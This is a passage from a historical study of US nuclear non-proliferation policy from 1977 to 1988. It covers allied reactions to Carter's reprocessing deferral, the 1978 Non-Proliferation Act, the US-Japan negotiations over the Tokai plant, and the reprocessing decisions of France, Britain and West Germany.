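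The offers of fuel and storage were important because they weakened other governments' reasons for reprocessing. A government has less reason to reprocess if it trusts its supplier of enriched uranium, and so doesn't need plutonium as insurance, or if it can send its spent fuel elsewhere instead of reprocessing it to deal with the waste. On 20 April 1977, a senator who favoured new enrichment technology at Oak Ridge claimed in the Congressional Record (1977) that a reliable American supply would also reduce other nations' need to build enrichment plants.

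The United States could increase its enrichment capacity without foreign help, but Congress had to fund the expansion and foreign buyers had to trust the promise of supply. Buyers had reason for doubt, because Washington had stopped taking orders in 1974 and, by Resources' account, its negotiators were aggressive and were rumoured to have threatened to cut off enriched uranium. The more often American officials threatened to stop deliveries, the less buyers could rely on a guarantee of supply. Storing spent fuel also required cooperation, since some country had to accept another's. In October 1977 the Carter administration said it was prepared to take a limited amount when this would help to prevent proliferation.

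The last part of the argument was that an international study would allow time for alternatives. While the study, which became the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation (INFCE), compared ways of fuelling reactors, governments might hesitate to commit themselves to plutonium, and engineers might find something better. *Pages 7-8 from FCO 66928* (2023) summarises an American paper in British government files that presented Carter's domestic decisions as having implications for other countries and requested consultations on international arrangements. *Carter. NLC-4-1-1-2-3* (2021) summarises a briefing that made endorsement of the study by other industrial countries the main non-proliferation objective for a summit and proposed multilateral help with fuel supply and spent fuel.

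INFCE could not begin without other countries, so they had some control over what it would examine. The State Department considered the long-term objectives "not achievable" without the "active and willing participation" of suppliers and consumers. France would take part only if the study covered reprocessing and the breeder. Once Washington accepted that condition, the study might endorse the technologies that Carter hoped to replace. His public proposal also did not require any country to stop building while the experts worked. After the first two sessions of the London economic summit in May, Carter told reporters that most of the other leaders wanted to continue using atomic power "in an expanding way" (American Presidency Project, *International Economic Summit Meeting Exchange With Reporters Following the First Two Sessions*, 1977). He thought that controlling weapons capability among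 countries with such different needs would probably be "our most difficult undertaking".

Senator Frank Church rejected the reasoning altogether. In June 1977 he argued that if the United States denied itself the breeder and plutonium recycling, it would risk leaving an international vacuum. Senator Howard Baker of Tennessee, where the Clinch River breeder was to be built, commended the speech in the Congressional Record (1977) and called for working with IAEA members on "a framework for living with plutonium". On this view, a country influences the rules for a technology by taking part in it. Carter's supporters could answer that American participation had helped to spread reprocessing, through the training and exchanges of the 1950s and 1960s. Church's objection was stronger for countries that were going to separate plutonium anyway, because the practical choice was then between better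 and worse controls.

### The reactions Washington had before the announcement

Carter knew much of this resistance before he spoke. He told reporters that he had discussed the proposed study with 15 or 20 national leaders. Britain's energy secretary raised the American policy with James Schlesinger, Carter's chief energy adviser, and other officials in Washington on 4 and 5 April, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 26 April 1977 vol 930 cc269-70W* (1977). On 4 April the State Department also drafted a table of foreign reactions to the planned statement. Its main entries were these:

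| Government or body | Who replied | On reprocessing and breeders | On the international study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain (apparently) | An assistant under-secretary | Flat American opposition would cause serious problems; reprocessing was necessary for waste handling and economic reasons | Supported it |
| West Germany | The chancellor | Reprocessing was essential; no unilateral American decision before full consultations | Would cooperate |
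| France | The foreign minister and the embassy | Reprocessing was a vital necessity | Would join only if it included reprocessing |
| Japan | The science and technology minister, among others | Great concern; the American approach was too abrupt | – |
| Italy | The prime minister | Italy needed energy autonomy and fast breeders | – |
| Canada | The external affairs minister | Welcomed the decisions, especially on reprocessing | – |
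| Sweden | The foreign minister | Highly supportive; stressed the need for spent-fuel arrangements | – |
| Netherlands | A senior foreign ministry official | Welcomed the initiatives, but existing plants were a fact and needed better safeguards | – |
| Iran | The Shah | The breeder seemed the only economically viable course | Supported study of alternatives |
| European Commission | A commissioner | Europe's needs differed from America's and included both technologies | Supported it |
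| IAEA | The director general | Serious concern about the approach to both | Welcomed it |

Canada and Sweden gave the clearest support. Canada had good reasons to do so. It had supplied the reactor that made India's plutonium, it exported uranium, and its power reactors ran on natural uranium and needed neither enrichment nor reprocessing. It could applaud the American decision without cancelling anything, and it asked Washington to go further by requiring customers to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accept inspection of all their nuclear sites. Sweden's support also had much to do with practical arrangements, as its request for help with spent fuel shows. Poland was generally favourable, with reservations. The Soviet Union was very cautious and preferred to consult further in the London suppliers' group.

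The table had much less on the countries where Ford's advisers had expected the example to do the most good. Pakistan's foreign secretary gave no substantive reply, Brazil had not yet answered, and South Korea and Taiwan were not listed. India worried about how the policy would affect its own reprocessing and the American fuel for its Tarapur power station. None of the listed governments offered to give up a reprocessing plant in response to the US deferral.

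West Germany and Japan objected both to the policy and to the way Washington was acting, and wanted consultations before any decision. Other countries might resist a policy they had no part in making, but the United States could not set an example if it waited for everyone to agree. Carter kept the deferral but softened its presentation. The French had asked him not to appear hostile to nuclear energy and to acknowledge that countries needed it, and his statement opened with those countries' dependence on foreign oil.

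The head of the IAEA, which would have to inspect any plants other countries built, gave the sharpest warning. He feared that the American approach, if applied internationally, would undercut the Non-Proliferation Treaty and lead countries to develop their own sensitive plants faster. Under the American plan, assured fuel supplies were supposed to make such plants unnecessary, but a country that expected restrictions might build one to escape them.

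### The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978

Carter intended to put his April policy into effect through two bills rather than rely on example. According to the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Policy Act of 1977*, these were a revised budget authorisation for the Energy Research and Development Administration and an act to control exports. On 27 April the White House described the export bill as a mix of denials, controls and incentives. The American Presidency Project's *Fact Sheet on the Proposed Nuclear Non-Proliferation Policy Act of 1977* (1977) admits that there is "no such thing as an effective unilateral non-proliferation policy".

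The bill worked through export licences. While Washington renegotiated its older agreements, a buyer would have to accept IAEA inspection of whatever it imported from the United States and of any plutonium made with it. It would also have to promise not to use American exports for explosives, and to obtain American approval before reprocessing the fuel or passing it to another country. New agreements would add stricter terms:

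- A state without nuclear weapons would have to open all its nuclear material and equipment to inspection, including what it had bought elsewhere or made itself.
- The American consent right would cover plutonium produced in American equipment, even if the fuel had come from another supplier.
- Cooperation would stop if the buyer exploded a nuclear device or seriously violated its inspection commitments.

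Carter wanted to bring existing customers under these terms by negotiation. His officials had warned of a significant risk of driving them to suppliers with looser rules, and the White House told Congress that an immediate moratorium on exports would damage relations with allies whose help it needed. The bill also allowed the president to grant exceptions. The State Department had pressed for this because Israel, India and South Africa, which all had sites closed to inspectors, would almost certainly refuse to open them.

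The House passed its version of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act by 411 votes to none in September 1977, the Senate passed the act by 88 to 3 in February 1978, and Carter signed it on 10 March. The law was tougher on existing customers than he had proposed. After a grace period of about two years, a state without nuclear weapons had to accept inspection of all its peaceful nuclear activities or lose American nuclear exports, whatever its old agreement said. The president could waive this requirement, but Congress could overturn the waiver.

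The act also wrote Carter's offer of fuel into law. It directed the president to seek international guarantees of supply and to propose a reserve of enough low-enriched uranium to run a hundred large reactors for a year. States without nuclear weapons could benefit only if they built no new enrichment or reprocessing plants under their own control and placed any existing ones under international auspices. Britain and France, as nuclear-weapon states, did not face that condition, which gave West Germany and Japan another reason to complain of discrimination.

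These terms went well beyond setting an example. A government might now give up reprocessing because it accepted the American argument, wanted guaranteed fuel or feared losing its existing supplies. After 1978, those motives are hard to tell apart in any country that depended on American fuel. Critics thought the act would be self-defeating. Frontline says the law was so strict that it drastically reduced American influence and the country's role in the nuclear trade. State Department officials had pointed out this danger the year before. However, reactor orders had been moving to European suppliers since before 1976, so the act can explain only part of that decline.

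The consent right also applied unevenly. The *Foreign Affairs* article *Plutonium, proliferation, and the price of reprocessing* explains that the United States could veto the reprocessing of fuel it had supplied to countries outside Euratom, but would make exceptions for fuel that moved within the community. France, Britain and West Germany were all members. Countries outside Euratom needed American approval even to send their spent fuel to a European plant. Japan was one of these countries, and it also had its own plant to start. In September 1978 Representative Jonathan Bingham, who had introduced the House bill, opened hearings on the requests then pending, which are recorded in the House Committee on International Relations' *Nuclear Fuel Transfer for Reprocessing* (1978).

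## Japan and the Tokai plant, 1977 to 1988

Japan's reprocessing plant was at Tokai, a coastal village north-east of Tokyo. A state corporation had built it with a French contractor for about $200 million, according to Charles Costello's study of declassified papers in Asia Pacific: Perspectives (2003). It could take 210 tonnes of spent fuel a year, about a seventh of what Barnwell's owners planned. American officials acknowledged in a State Department briefing paper, *US Japanese Negotiations on the Tokai Mura Reprocessing Facility* (November 1980), that they had urged Japan in the late 1960s to build the plant. By early 1977 it was nearly ready to start, and it depended on fuel of American origin. It was the only finished plant in an allied country over which Washington held a legal veto.

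The veto came from a clause in the two countries' 1968 nuclear agreement. Japan could reprocess American fuel at home only after both governments had jointly determined that safeguards (the inspections and accounting meant to reveal any diversion to weapons) would work there. Japanese negotiators had objected to the clause, according to Yamamura, Suda and colleagues' *Study on the Effect of the U.S. Non-proliferation Policy on Japan's Nuclear* (2014), a history from the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, which now owns the plant. The Americans answered that they only wanted to keep the right to judge the safeguards, and both sides understood the joint determination to be a technical test. It became political in November 1976, when Washington asked for talks about it a few weeks after Ford's statement.

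Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, explained in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Brzezinski) to President* that the United States wanted to avoid certifying Tokai because its policy assumed that nobody could adequately safeguard reprocessing. The US veto also did not cover spent fuel from a British-supplied reactor at Tokai. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency calculated that this fuel could provide all the plutonium that Japan's next breeder needed.

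### Japan's case

By the State Department's figure, Japan drew three-quarters of its energy from the oil states of the Middle East, and the 1973 Arab oil embargo had shown how exposed it was. Prime Minister Takeo Fukuda publicly called Tokai "a life and death issue". But Tokai was only a pilot plant and could not reduce Japan's dependence on Middle Eastern oil for many years, if ever. Ryukichi Imai, the nuclear executive who acted as Fukuda's envoy, conceded in April 1977 that plutonium was not yet an economic fuel and that Japan had no near-term need to commercialise it. He wanted Japan to keep learning how to extract, handle and burn plutonium so that it would have the option of using it later.

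Japan's stronger argument was that it should be treated equally. West Germany had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty on the same terms, but as a member of Euratom it needed no American consent to reprocess and was already running an experimental reprocessing plant. Japan had ratified the treaty only in June 1976, and Imai told American officials that it had joined to obtain the peaceful benefits promised in Article IV, which the United States now seemed about to deny. He added that Japan had built its nuclear programme under American guidance, so a sudden change in American policy would breed distrust.

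The two governments also disagreed about the danger. Japanese officials thought it unlikely that anyone would choose power-station plutonium for weapons. In February 1977 an American arms control official told a Japanese diplomat in Austria that this common belief was wrong, according to a cable described in The Japan Times' *Spent fuel good enough for bomb, U.S. told Japan in 1977* (2013). Vice President Walter Mondale had been blunter in Tokyo a few weeks earlier, when Japan was about to open its own reprocessing plant. Speaking of French and West German exports, he told Fukuda that plants able to produce weapons-grade material were "simply bomb factories".

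### The April and June talks

The first round of talks was under way when Carter announced his policy on 7 April. He told reporters that countries such as Germany and Japan had "a perfect right to go ahead" with their own reprocessing. Joseph Nye later denied that Japan had an exemption, but Japanese negotiators kept quoting Carter. The United States wanted to put off a decision on Tokai until it had dealt with Euratom. Both governments said they wanted to end the unequal treatment of Japan and West Germany. Japan wanted to do this by starting its plant, and the United States by persuading the Europeans to stop theirs.

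Imai proposed a compromise to Nye in a private conversation on 14 April, recorded in the U.S. State Department's *Non-Proliferation and Reprocessing in Japan* (1977). Japan would acknowledge the danger of plutonium and consider changes to the plant. In return, Washington would accept that four parties could work with plutonium: the United States, the Soviet Union, the European Community and Japan. American officials disliked the proposal's open discrimination, and Michael Armacost of the National Security Council staff dismissed the promised cooperation as "rhetorical support". The proposal nevertheless contained the outline of the September agreement.

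By late May the American position had weakened. Euratom had refused to negotiate, leaders at the London summit had shown little enthusiasm for Carter's international study, and members of Congress were resisting his domestic breeder reactor plans. A deal with Japan was now one of the few results he could still achieve. Before the second round of talks began on 2 June, officials gave Carter four options: run Tokai as a test of safeguards, alter it to test both the normal process and a modified one, run it only in a modified form, or ask Japan to delay in exchange for fuel and other inducements. He told his negotiators to explore only the third option.

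The Americans wanted the plant modified for coprocessing, a variant of PUREX that left some uranium with the plutonium so that the plant never yielded pure plutonium. Some versions also kept some of the fission products to protect against theft. The Japanese had no detailed counter-offer, and the delegations agreed to send experts to the plant. They also reached an informal understanding that Japan shared the American concern about plutonium and that the United States did not intend to discriminate against Japan or obstruct its long-term programme.

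### What the joint technical group found

American and Japanese specialists worked together from 27 June to 11 July and compared fourteen alternatives with the original design. They estimated how long each would hold up fuel for two Japanese reactors, the experimental breeder Joyo and Fugen, a prototype that could burn plutonium. Yamamura and colleagues reproduce the results, of which these are a selection:

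| Way of running Tokai | Delay | Added cost | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate the plutonium, then blend it with an equal amount of uranium | 5 years | $240 million | Operators could easily return to pure plutonium |
| Leave one part of uranium with two parts of plutonium in the last purification stage | 5 years | $240 million | A small change would restore the original process |
| Keep all the uranium and plutonium together, at about 100 to 1 | 7 years | $1 billion | Product too dilute for breeder fuel |
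| The same, with some fission products left in | 12 to 14 years | $2.2 billion | Remote handling at every later step |
| Add radioactive cobalt to pure plutonium | 7 to 14 years | $1.1 billion | Shielded fuel factory needed |
| Keep the original process and give inspectors better instruments | Up to 3 years | Depends on equipment | Plant still yields pure plutonium |

The changes that gave real protection would have severely damaged the programme Tokai was meant to support, while the cheap ones were easy to reverse. Radiation strong enough to deter a thief would also have made the inspectors' work harder.

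The Americans thought the cost estimates were inflated. Smith, Holbrooke and Nye (1977) noted in *Options Paper to the President on the Japanese Nuclear Reprocessing Facility* that the estimates included interest on idle plants and assumed that Japan could not get plutonium elsewhere. Without those assumptions, the cost of running Tokai normally for a while and then testing coprocessing fell from $241–380 million to $49–85 million. But they admitted that nobody knew how much plutonium Japan could obtain elsewhere or at what price.

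The decisive objection was that coprocessing would achieve so little. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission advised on 3 August that a country with a suitable facility could recover the plutonium from a coprocessed blend, possibly within days. Ten days later, Brzezinski told Carter that none of the technical options was very good and that coprocessing would push Japan in a direction specialists did not consider promising. Smith and his co-authors pointed out that the United States was not asking Europeans to coprocess and had never done it itself. They also conceded that a demand to rebuild the plant would go far beyond the judgement on safeguards that the 1968 agreement provided for, a legal point Japan had been making since the spring.

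### Mansfield's intervention

Mike Mansfield, a former Senate majority leader who had just arrived in Tokyo as ambassador, cabled Washington on 12 July, the day after the experts finished. He warned that a continued dispute would have "long lasting, severe, and widespread" consequences and that delay would harden both sides' positions. He also thought it would look bad to let Britain, France and West Germany reprocess while showing distrust of Japan. Carter wrote on the cable that he would personally expedite a compromise, and that Mansfield could ask Fukuda to suggest alternatives.

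A Kyodo report in The Japan Times credits Mansfield with persuading Carter to let the plant run. Yamamura and colleagues give at least as much credit to the experts, who had shown American officials that no technical fix was worthwhile. The timing supports this view. In July Carter promised a quick decision, but he held out for a commitment to coprocessing until August 31, so Mansfield's cable seems to have done more to speed up the settlement than to shape its terms.

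Officials then had to explain why Tokai was an exception. They feared that Brazil, Pakistan and India would demand the same treatment, and that American companies would ask to open Barnwell. Smith and colleagues planned to answer that Tokai was a finished pilot plant in a country that had joined the treaty, and that it would make plutonium only for experiments. Barnwell was far larger and the American reactor programme did not need it. These were real differences, but by relying on them officials replaced a general objection to reprocessing with a judgement about which countries could be trusted with it.

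### The agreement of September 1977

Gerard Smith, Carter's special representative for non-proliferation, opened the third round of talks in Tokyo on 29 August opposite Sosuke Uno, the head of Japan's Science and Technology Agency. Smith now accepted that Tokai could start in its normal mode. In return he wanted Japan to switch to coprocessing after two years, store its plutonium mixed with uranium and put off all use of plutonium in ordinary reactors, including for research. Uno offered to postpone commercial use but not research. The Americans agreed after hearing that the research would need only about five kilograms for the time being, less than the IAEA considers enough for one bomb.

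On the second day, Uno offered to delay building a plant that would convert Tokai's plutonium solution into solid oxide. Smith (1977), in *Significance of the Japanese Offer to Delay Construction of the Plutonium Conversion*, told Washington that this was a very important concession. Japan had already spent $5 million on the design and budgeted for construction, which was due to start that year and finish by 1980 at a cost of about $15 million. Japan could not use Tokai's plutonium as fuel without the plant. Because the design could not handle a mixed product, going ahead would also have suggested that Japan did not intend to adopt coprocessing. Smith expected the offer to hurt Uno politically. He was less pleased when the Japanese added that someone must secure other plutonium for their research in the meantime.

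By the third day the argument was over one word. The American text committed Japan to convert Tokai after two years unless both governments agreed that coprocessing would not be effective. The Japanese text committed it to do so only if both agreed that it would be. Washington could therefore force the conversion under its own text by withholding agreement, and Tokyo could block it under the Japanese text in the same way. Carter refused to give way when Smith first asked. Brzezinski tried again on 31 August, twelve hours before Smith was due to leave Tokyo, and Carter relented. His answer arrived shortly before the final session on 1 September.

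The two governments signed the formal determination in Washington on 12 September, and Tokai began work ten days later. Japan had agreed to:

- run the plant in its original mode for two years, on no more than 99 tonnes of American-origin fuel;
- postpone the conversion plant for two years;
- study coprocessing, give the results to INFCE and help the IAEA improve its safeguards;
- convert Tokai afterwards if both governments found coprocessing feasible and effective;
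- take no major steps towards another reprocessing plant for two years;
- postpone for two years any decision to use plutonium commercially in light-water reactors.

Spent fuel is usually about one per cent plutonium, so 99 tonnes would yield about a tonne, enough for some 120 bombs by the IAEA's measure. *Nuclear fuel cycle in Japan*, a 1978 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, welcomed Washington's flexibility but judged the fundamental problem unresolved, because the US government was trying to curb plutonium while the Japanese government saw it as a key to future energy.

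### Concession or purchase

The outcome can be read as an American retreat. The United States had said that nobody could adequately safeguard reprocessing, then let an ally reprocess in an unmodified plant. Brzezinski told Carter in a summary on 31 August that Japan understood it would get no American fuel for Tokai after two years unless it accepted coprocessing. Japan never accepted it, but the United States extended permission anyway.

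State Department officials saw it differently, writing in a 1980 briefing paper that Japan had settled a range of nuclear issues largely on terms favourable to the United States. Takeda (2010), in *Changing Japan–U.S. Relationship in the 1970s and Nuclear Power Development*, argues that Japan was the only close ally to approve the framework of Carter's policy, and that this gave it influence. In his account, Japan's cooperation and the Europeans' refusal to cooperate both blocked the policy. Takeda also wrote the chapter on Tokai in the study by Yamamura and colleagues, so that study's agreement with him is not independent support.

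Several of the promises changed little about what Japan would otherwise have done. By November 1980, more than three years after start-up, Japan had reprocessed about 79 tonnes, so the 99-tonne limit had not yet held the plant back. The limit did oblige Japan to keep returning for permission, which American officials could use to obtain further commitments. Japan had no commercial plans ready for using plutonium in light-water reactors, so it had none to postpone. The second reprocessing plant was also at an early stage, and in 1980 a Japanese government research institute concluded that the country did not need it, according to the National Security Archive's *Japan Announces Policy Change on Plutonium Overhang* (2018).

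The conversion plant first handled radioactive material in October 1983, about three years later than planned. Japanese engineers had changed its design in the meantime. Their research found too many problems with coprocessing at Tokai, but they developed a way to turn plutonium and uranium solutions into a mixed oxide powder using microwaves, so the new plant did not make pure plutonium oxide. This was a lasting but modest result of the American pressure, because Tokai still produced pure plutonium solution before the blending.

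Washington also told India, which wanted to reprocess at Tarapur, that even Japan was holding back. Smith had hoped to use the postponement of the conversion plant as an argument of this kind. It was weaker than he wanted because an Indian official could reply that Tokai was running. Japan had also agreed to the postponements in exchange for the permission it needed under the fuel agreement, not because Barnwell stood idle.

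### From extensions to long-term consent, 1979 to 1988

The two years ended before INFCE did, and in October 1979 the governments extended the arrangement to April 1980. In July 1980 they extended it again, to April 1981, and approved the redesigned conversion plant. Smith wanted to replace such case-by-case decisions with long-term approval. Carter's officials debated the idea in a 1980 review of policy towards allies but did not carry it through before he lost the election. In February 1981, a month after Ronald Reagan took office, the two governments allowed the plant to reprocess another 50 tonnes and extended the deadline by a few weeks.

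Reagan did not object to reprocessing in allied countries with advanced nuclear programmes. The National Security Archive quotes Mansfield, who had stayed on as ambassador, calling the American curbs a "thorn in the Japanese side". He wanted them removed completely. Senator John Glenn opposed an exception for Japan. On 30 October 1981 the two governments agreed that Tokai could run at its full 210 tonnes a year until they negotiated a lasting arrangement. They also accepted that Japan would build another reprocessing plant and continue research on plutonium in light-water reactors. Four years after Carter's compromise, the main restriction left was the need to renew permission.

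A lasting arrangement took much longer than expected. In June 1982 Reagan decided to offer Japan advance consent, under which Washington would approve a whole programme once instead of judging each shipment or each year's reprocessing. But the 1978 Non-Proliferation Act required his officials to renegotiate the underlying agreement on stricter terms, and they insisted on negotiating the two together. The old agreement ran until 2003, so Japan saw no reason to accept new controls early. Ten meetings between 1982 and 1984 made no progress. Japan gave way on this point in 1985, and the governments signed a new agreement in November 1987.

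The agreement gave Japan thirty years of advance consent to reprocess at listed plants, to store plutonium and make fuel from it, and to send spent fuel to Britain and France. Japan could add future plants by notifying Washington, provided their safeguards followed a concept the two governments had agreed on. This opened the way for the large plant later built at Rokkasho and the Monju breeder. The United States could suspend its consent only in extreme cases, such as Japan's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty or a sharply increased threat to American security. In exchange, it gained the wider consent right the 1978 act required and a say in how Japan guarded plutonium in transit.

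The agreement met strong resistance in Washington. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission opposed it because it covered plants for which nobody had yet worked out safeguards. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger worried that it set no limit on the quantity or purpose of the plutonium. In December 1987 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee voted 15 to 3 to send it back to Reagan. Glenn and his allies called it a blank cheque and asked where the government would draw the line when other countries wanted the same. Supporters replied that if Washington refused, Japan would buy its enriched uranium elsewhere and the United States would lose what influence it had.

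Much of the dispute was about "timely warning", a phrase in American law. Officials considering reprocessing abroad had to ask whether the United States would learn of a diversion early enough to act before the other country had a bomb. Opponents treated this as a technical question about inspection and doubted that inspectors could give such warning at a very large plant. The administration also counted political evidence, reasoning that others would notice preparations for a bomb because Japan was an open democracy with a public hostile to nuclear weapons and close ties to American laboratories and companies. That was a reasonable judgement about Japan in 1988, but it offered less assurance about a government thirty years later, which would have the plutonium even if its politics had changed.

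On 21 March 1988 the Senate rejected a resolution against the agreement by 53 votes to 30, and the agreement took effect in July. Reagan's officials hoped it would help them win similar terms from Euratom, but the Europeans held out until the 1990s and let their old agreement lapse for a time. When Bill Clinton, who was more critical of plutonium fuel, became president in 1993, the United States had already given Japan its consent, and his administration had no ordinary legal means of stopping Japan's programme.

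## Why France, Britain and West Germany went ahead, 1977 to 1982

Japan needed American permission to reprocess most of its fuel, while France, Britain and West Germany, as members of Euratom, did not. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 threatened to end American nuclear exports to Euratom unless Euratom granted Washington a veto over reprocessing, but Carter extended the deadline. Oplinger, a member of the National Security Council staff, wrote in a 1980 memorandum, *PRC Option's Paper re Non-Proliferation*, that nobody in the administration was contemplating an embargo. These three countries therefore come closest to showing how much the American example could influence others when Washington had little leverage.

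### France

France had little oil, and its government had responded to the 1973 embargo by ordering light-water reactors in series. French planners expected these reactors to supply plutonium for breeders, which would eventually free the country from importing uranium as well as oil. President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing later compared the uranium in French soil, if burned in breeders, to the oil reserves of Saudi Arabia. Carter's advisers had reasoned that a country with plenty of uranium and coal could wait, but the French did not think France was such a country.

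The French were also well ahead in building breeders. Phénix, a 250-megawatt demonstration plant, had been running since 1973. The government had already backed its successor, Superphénix, a 1,200-megawatt breeder at Creys-Malville on the Rhône, more than three times the size of the Clinch River plant. Italian and German utilities took shares in it. The decree authorising construction came in May 1977, about five weeks after Carter's announcement. Construction continued after a protest that July, when tens of thousands of people marched towards the site and a police grenade killed one of them, a teacher named Vital Michalon.

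The state company Cogema began reprocessing light-water reactor fuel at La Hague, on the Normandy coast, in 1976. It planned to enlarge the existing plant to 800 tonnes a year and to build another of the same capacity, UP3, for foreign customers. Together the plants could reprocess 1,600 tonnes of spent fuel a year. At one per cent plutonium, that would yield 16 tonnes of plutonium, enough for 2,000 bombs by the IAEA's measure. The government issued the formal decrees for the expansion in May 1981, in the last days of Giscard's presidency, and the Socialists who replaced him kept the plan.

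*Nonproliferation Planning Assumptions*, a 1980 decision paper for President Carter's cabinet-level Policy Review Committee, ranked the French programme as the most ambitious among the allies. It reported that France planned to have four large breeders running by the mid-1990s, but that rising construction costs were delaying breeders even there.

France had promised in December 1976 to export no more reprocessing plants, but it could still build more at home. It already had nuclear weapons, so expanding La Hague could not add to the number of nuclear-armed states, whereas a plant in Pakistan might. The promise also suited Cogema commercially, since a country that could not buy a plant might pay to have its fuel reprocessed in France.

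This arrangement was weak because the customer owned the plutonium. Once Cogema shipped it back, a country with no reprocessing plant would hold the material that the export halt was supposed to keep from it. In *Nonproliferation Strategy for 1980 and Beyond* (1980), a memorandum to Carter, Secretary of State Cyrus Vance and non-proliferation envoy Gerard Smith accepted that the French and British plants posed no direct new risk where they stood. Smith was less comfortable with the terms on which the two countries would return plutonium.

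### Britain and the Windscale Inquiry

Britain had been reprocessing power-station fuel at Windscale, on the Cumbrian coast, for more than a decade. Its first commercial stations, the Magnox reactors, used metal fuel that deteriorated in storage, so operators had to reprocess it within a year or so. The newer advanced gas-cooled reactors used uranium oxide fuel in steel cladding, which could be stored for longer. British Nuclear Fuels Limited (BNFL), the state-owned fuel company, wanted to build the Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (THORP) to reprocess 1,200 tonnes of oxide fuel a year. British reactors would use about half of this capacity and foreign customers the rest.

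Peter Shore, the environment secretary, took over the planning decision on THORP from the county council and appointed a High Court judge, Roger Parker, to hold a public inquiry. It sat for 100 days in 1977 and heard more than four million words of evidence. Shore defended its findings in the Commons on 22 March 1978 (Hansard). He rejected the common belief that THORP was the first step in a breeder programme. Britain's Magnox fuel already supplied enough plutonium for a first commercial breeder and seven more, so he had to justify the new plant on other grounds, mainly waste and foreign business.

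Shore argued that steel-clad fuel could not stay in storage ponds indefinitely because it might deteriorate and become a serious hazard. Reprocessing would let engineers turn the most radioactive waste into glass for eventual burial, which he considered better than burying the fuel with its plutonium still inside. He also thought that a country that put off the decision would probably reprocess in the end, with older fuel and fewer experienced staff. For these reasons, he did not regard the American decision as a model. American fuel had zirconium cladding, which lasted longer in water, and the United States had probably the world's largest concentration of natural uranium.

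Opponents answered with the American argument. Some wanted Britain to wait two years for the result of INFCE, the international study Carter had proposed. David Steel, the Liberal leader, made this case in the deciding debate, printed in Hansard's *Windscale Special Development Order* (1978). He quoted both Ford and Carter to show that the American policy had support from both parties. He said that building the plant while some forty governments were still studying the question would encourage others to do the same. He wanted those who favoured the plant to carry the burden of proof, the rule Ford had adopted in October 1976.

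He also doubted that a later government would cancel a plant once work had begun, whatever INFCE found. He compared the plant to Concorde, the supersonic airliner. Ministers had told Parliament in 1962 that Concorde would cost £150–170 million, and by 1978 the figure was £1,137 million.

Parker's report, as Steel quoted it, conceded to opponents that a country holding separated plutonium could make a bomb faster, and with less risk of being detected in time, than one without it. It also accepted that the inspection system needed strengthening. But Parker concluded that reprocessing other countries' fuel would reinforce non-proliferation policy. Shore explained to MPs that a country refused the service might build its own plant, where outsiders would find it harder to supervise the plutonium. Material returned from Windscale, he said, would arrive in known quantities, under inspection and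 for a declared use.

To meet the objection that Britain would still be sending plutonium abroad, Parker suggested returning it as fuel rods that had already spent time in a reactor, so that their radiation would deter thieves. When Robin Cook, a Labour MP, asked whether the contracts would require this, Shore said only that the government would examine such methods in the nine or ten years before the plant opened.

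David Owen, the foreign secretary, told the Commons that the Carter administration would prefer Britain to wait for INFCE. He said that many governments had joined the study only on condition that it would not delay their decisions. Building work on the reprocessing plant itself would not start until late 1981 or 1982, so engineers could still take account of INFCE's findings. Owen added that the British hoped to use the intervening years to persuade the Americans of their view.

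Another Labour MP, Leo Abse, asked why a two-year delay at Windscale would lead any country to build its own plant, when even an experienced one needed about a decade to do so. Owen replied that Japan was not new to reprocessing. Twelve countries already had reprocessing plants, counting small pilot and laboratory ones, and at least three more were planning them.

Owen's answer fit Japan but not most of BNFL's other potential customers. Switzerland and Sweden were looking for somewhere to send spent fuel, and neither planned a large national plant. Japan did, and it kept its plans while signing contracts with the Europeans. The British argument that the reprocessing service would reinforce non-proliferation required the service to remove the wish for a national plant. It may have given Japan less reason to hurry, but Japan still wanted a plant of its own.

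The Conservative leadership supported the government, and Shore later told MPs that the government had won the March vote by a substantial majority. In May the Commons defeated Steel's motion to withdraw the planning order, and BNFL had its permission. The American example did not delay the plant, though it gave THORP's opponents a respectable authority to cite and obliged ministers to explain themselves in public.

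### West Germany

West German utilities had a legal reason to reprocess. A 1976 amendment to the Atomic Energy Act required them to recover the usable material in spent fuel, and let them dispose of the fuel as waste only if recovery was technically impossible or uneconomic. The authorities also required evidence that an operator had made arrangements for its spent fuel before they would license a new reactor. A utility with no reprocessing plan could therefore be refused a licence for its next power station. American officials recognised this in 1980, when the PRC paper attributed German interest in a larger reprocessing plant mainly to waste law, and much less to any need for plutonium.

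The industry planned to meet the requirement with a single large complex containing a reprocessing plant for 1,400 tonnes a year, a plutonium fuel factory and a repository in salt deep underground. In February 1977 Ernst Albrecht, the premier of Lower Saxony, chose a site at Gorleben, near the East German border. Carter announced his deferral six weeks later. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt's government had already told Washington that it considered reprocessing essential, and it continued to support the complex.

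Local farmers and the national anti-nuclear movement opposed the reprocessing plant. In the spring of 1979 Albrecht held a week of hearings in Hanover, at which German and foreign experts argued both sides. The reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania began on the opening day, and about 100,000 people demonstrated in the city that weekend. On 16 May Albrecht announced that the plant could be made safe but was not politically feasible. He let exploration of the salt continue.

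Gorleben was the largest reprocessing project that any of the three countries gave up in these years, and Albrecht stopped it because of opposition at home. American criticism of plutonium may have helped the protesters, but he did not give it as his reason. In response, the federal and state governments agreed that September to keep reprocessing as their aim, but they allowed for smaller plants and ordered research into burying spent fuel without reprocessing it. American officials regretted the interest in small, dispersed plants because they wanted reprocessing confined to a few large sites. But they were pleased that Germans were beginning to question whether waste disposal required reprocessing.

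Schmidt took a similar middle position on breeders. In June 1979 he told *Time* magazine that Germany needed a few more years to decide about the fast breeder and had to keep the option open. Gus Speth, who chaired the White House Council on Environmental Quality, quoted the interview in *Implementation of the President's Non-Proliferation Policy* (1980) as evidence that allies were less committed to plutonium than American diplomats assumed. He was right that Schmidt had not decided on commercial breeders, but Germany was still building a 300-megawatt prototype at Kalkar. In December 1982 the Bundestag, the federal parliament, dropped its political reservation about starting the reactor.

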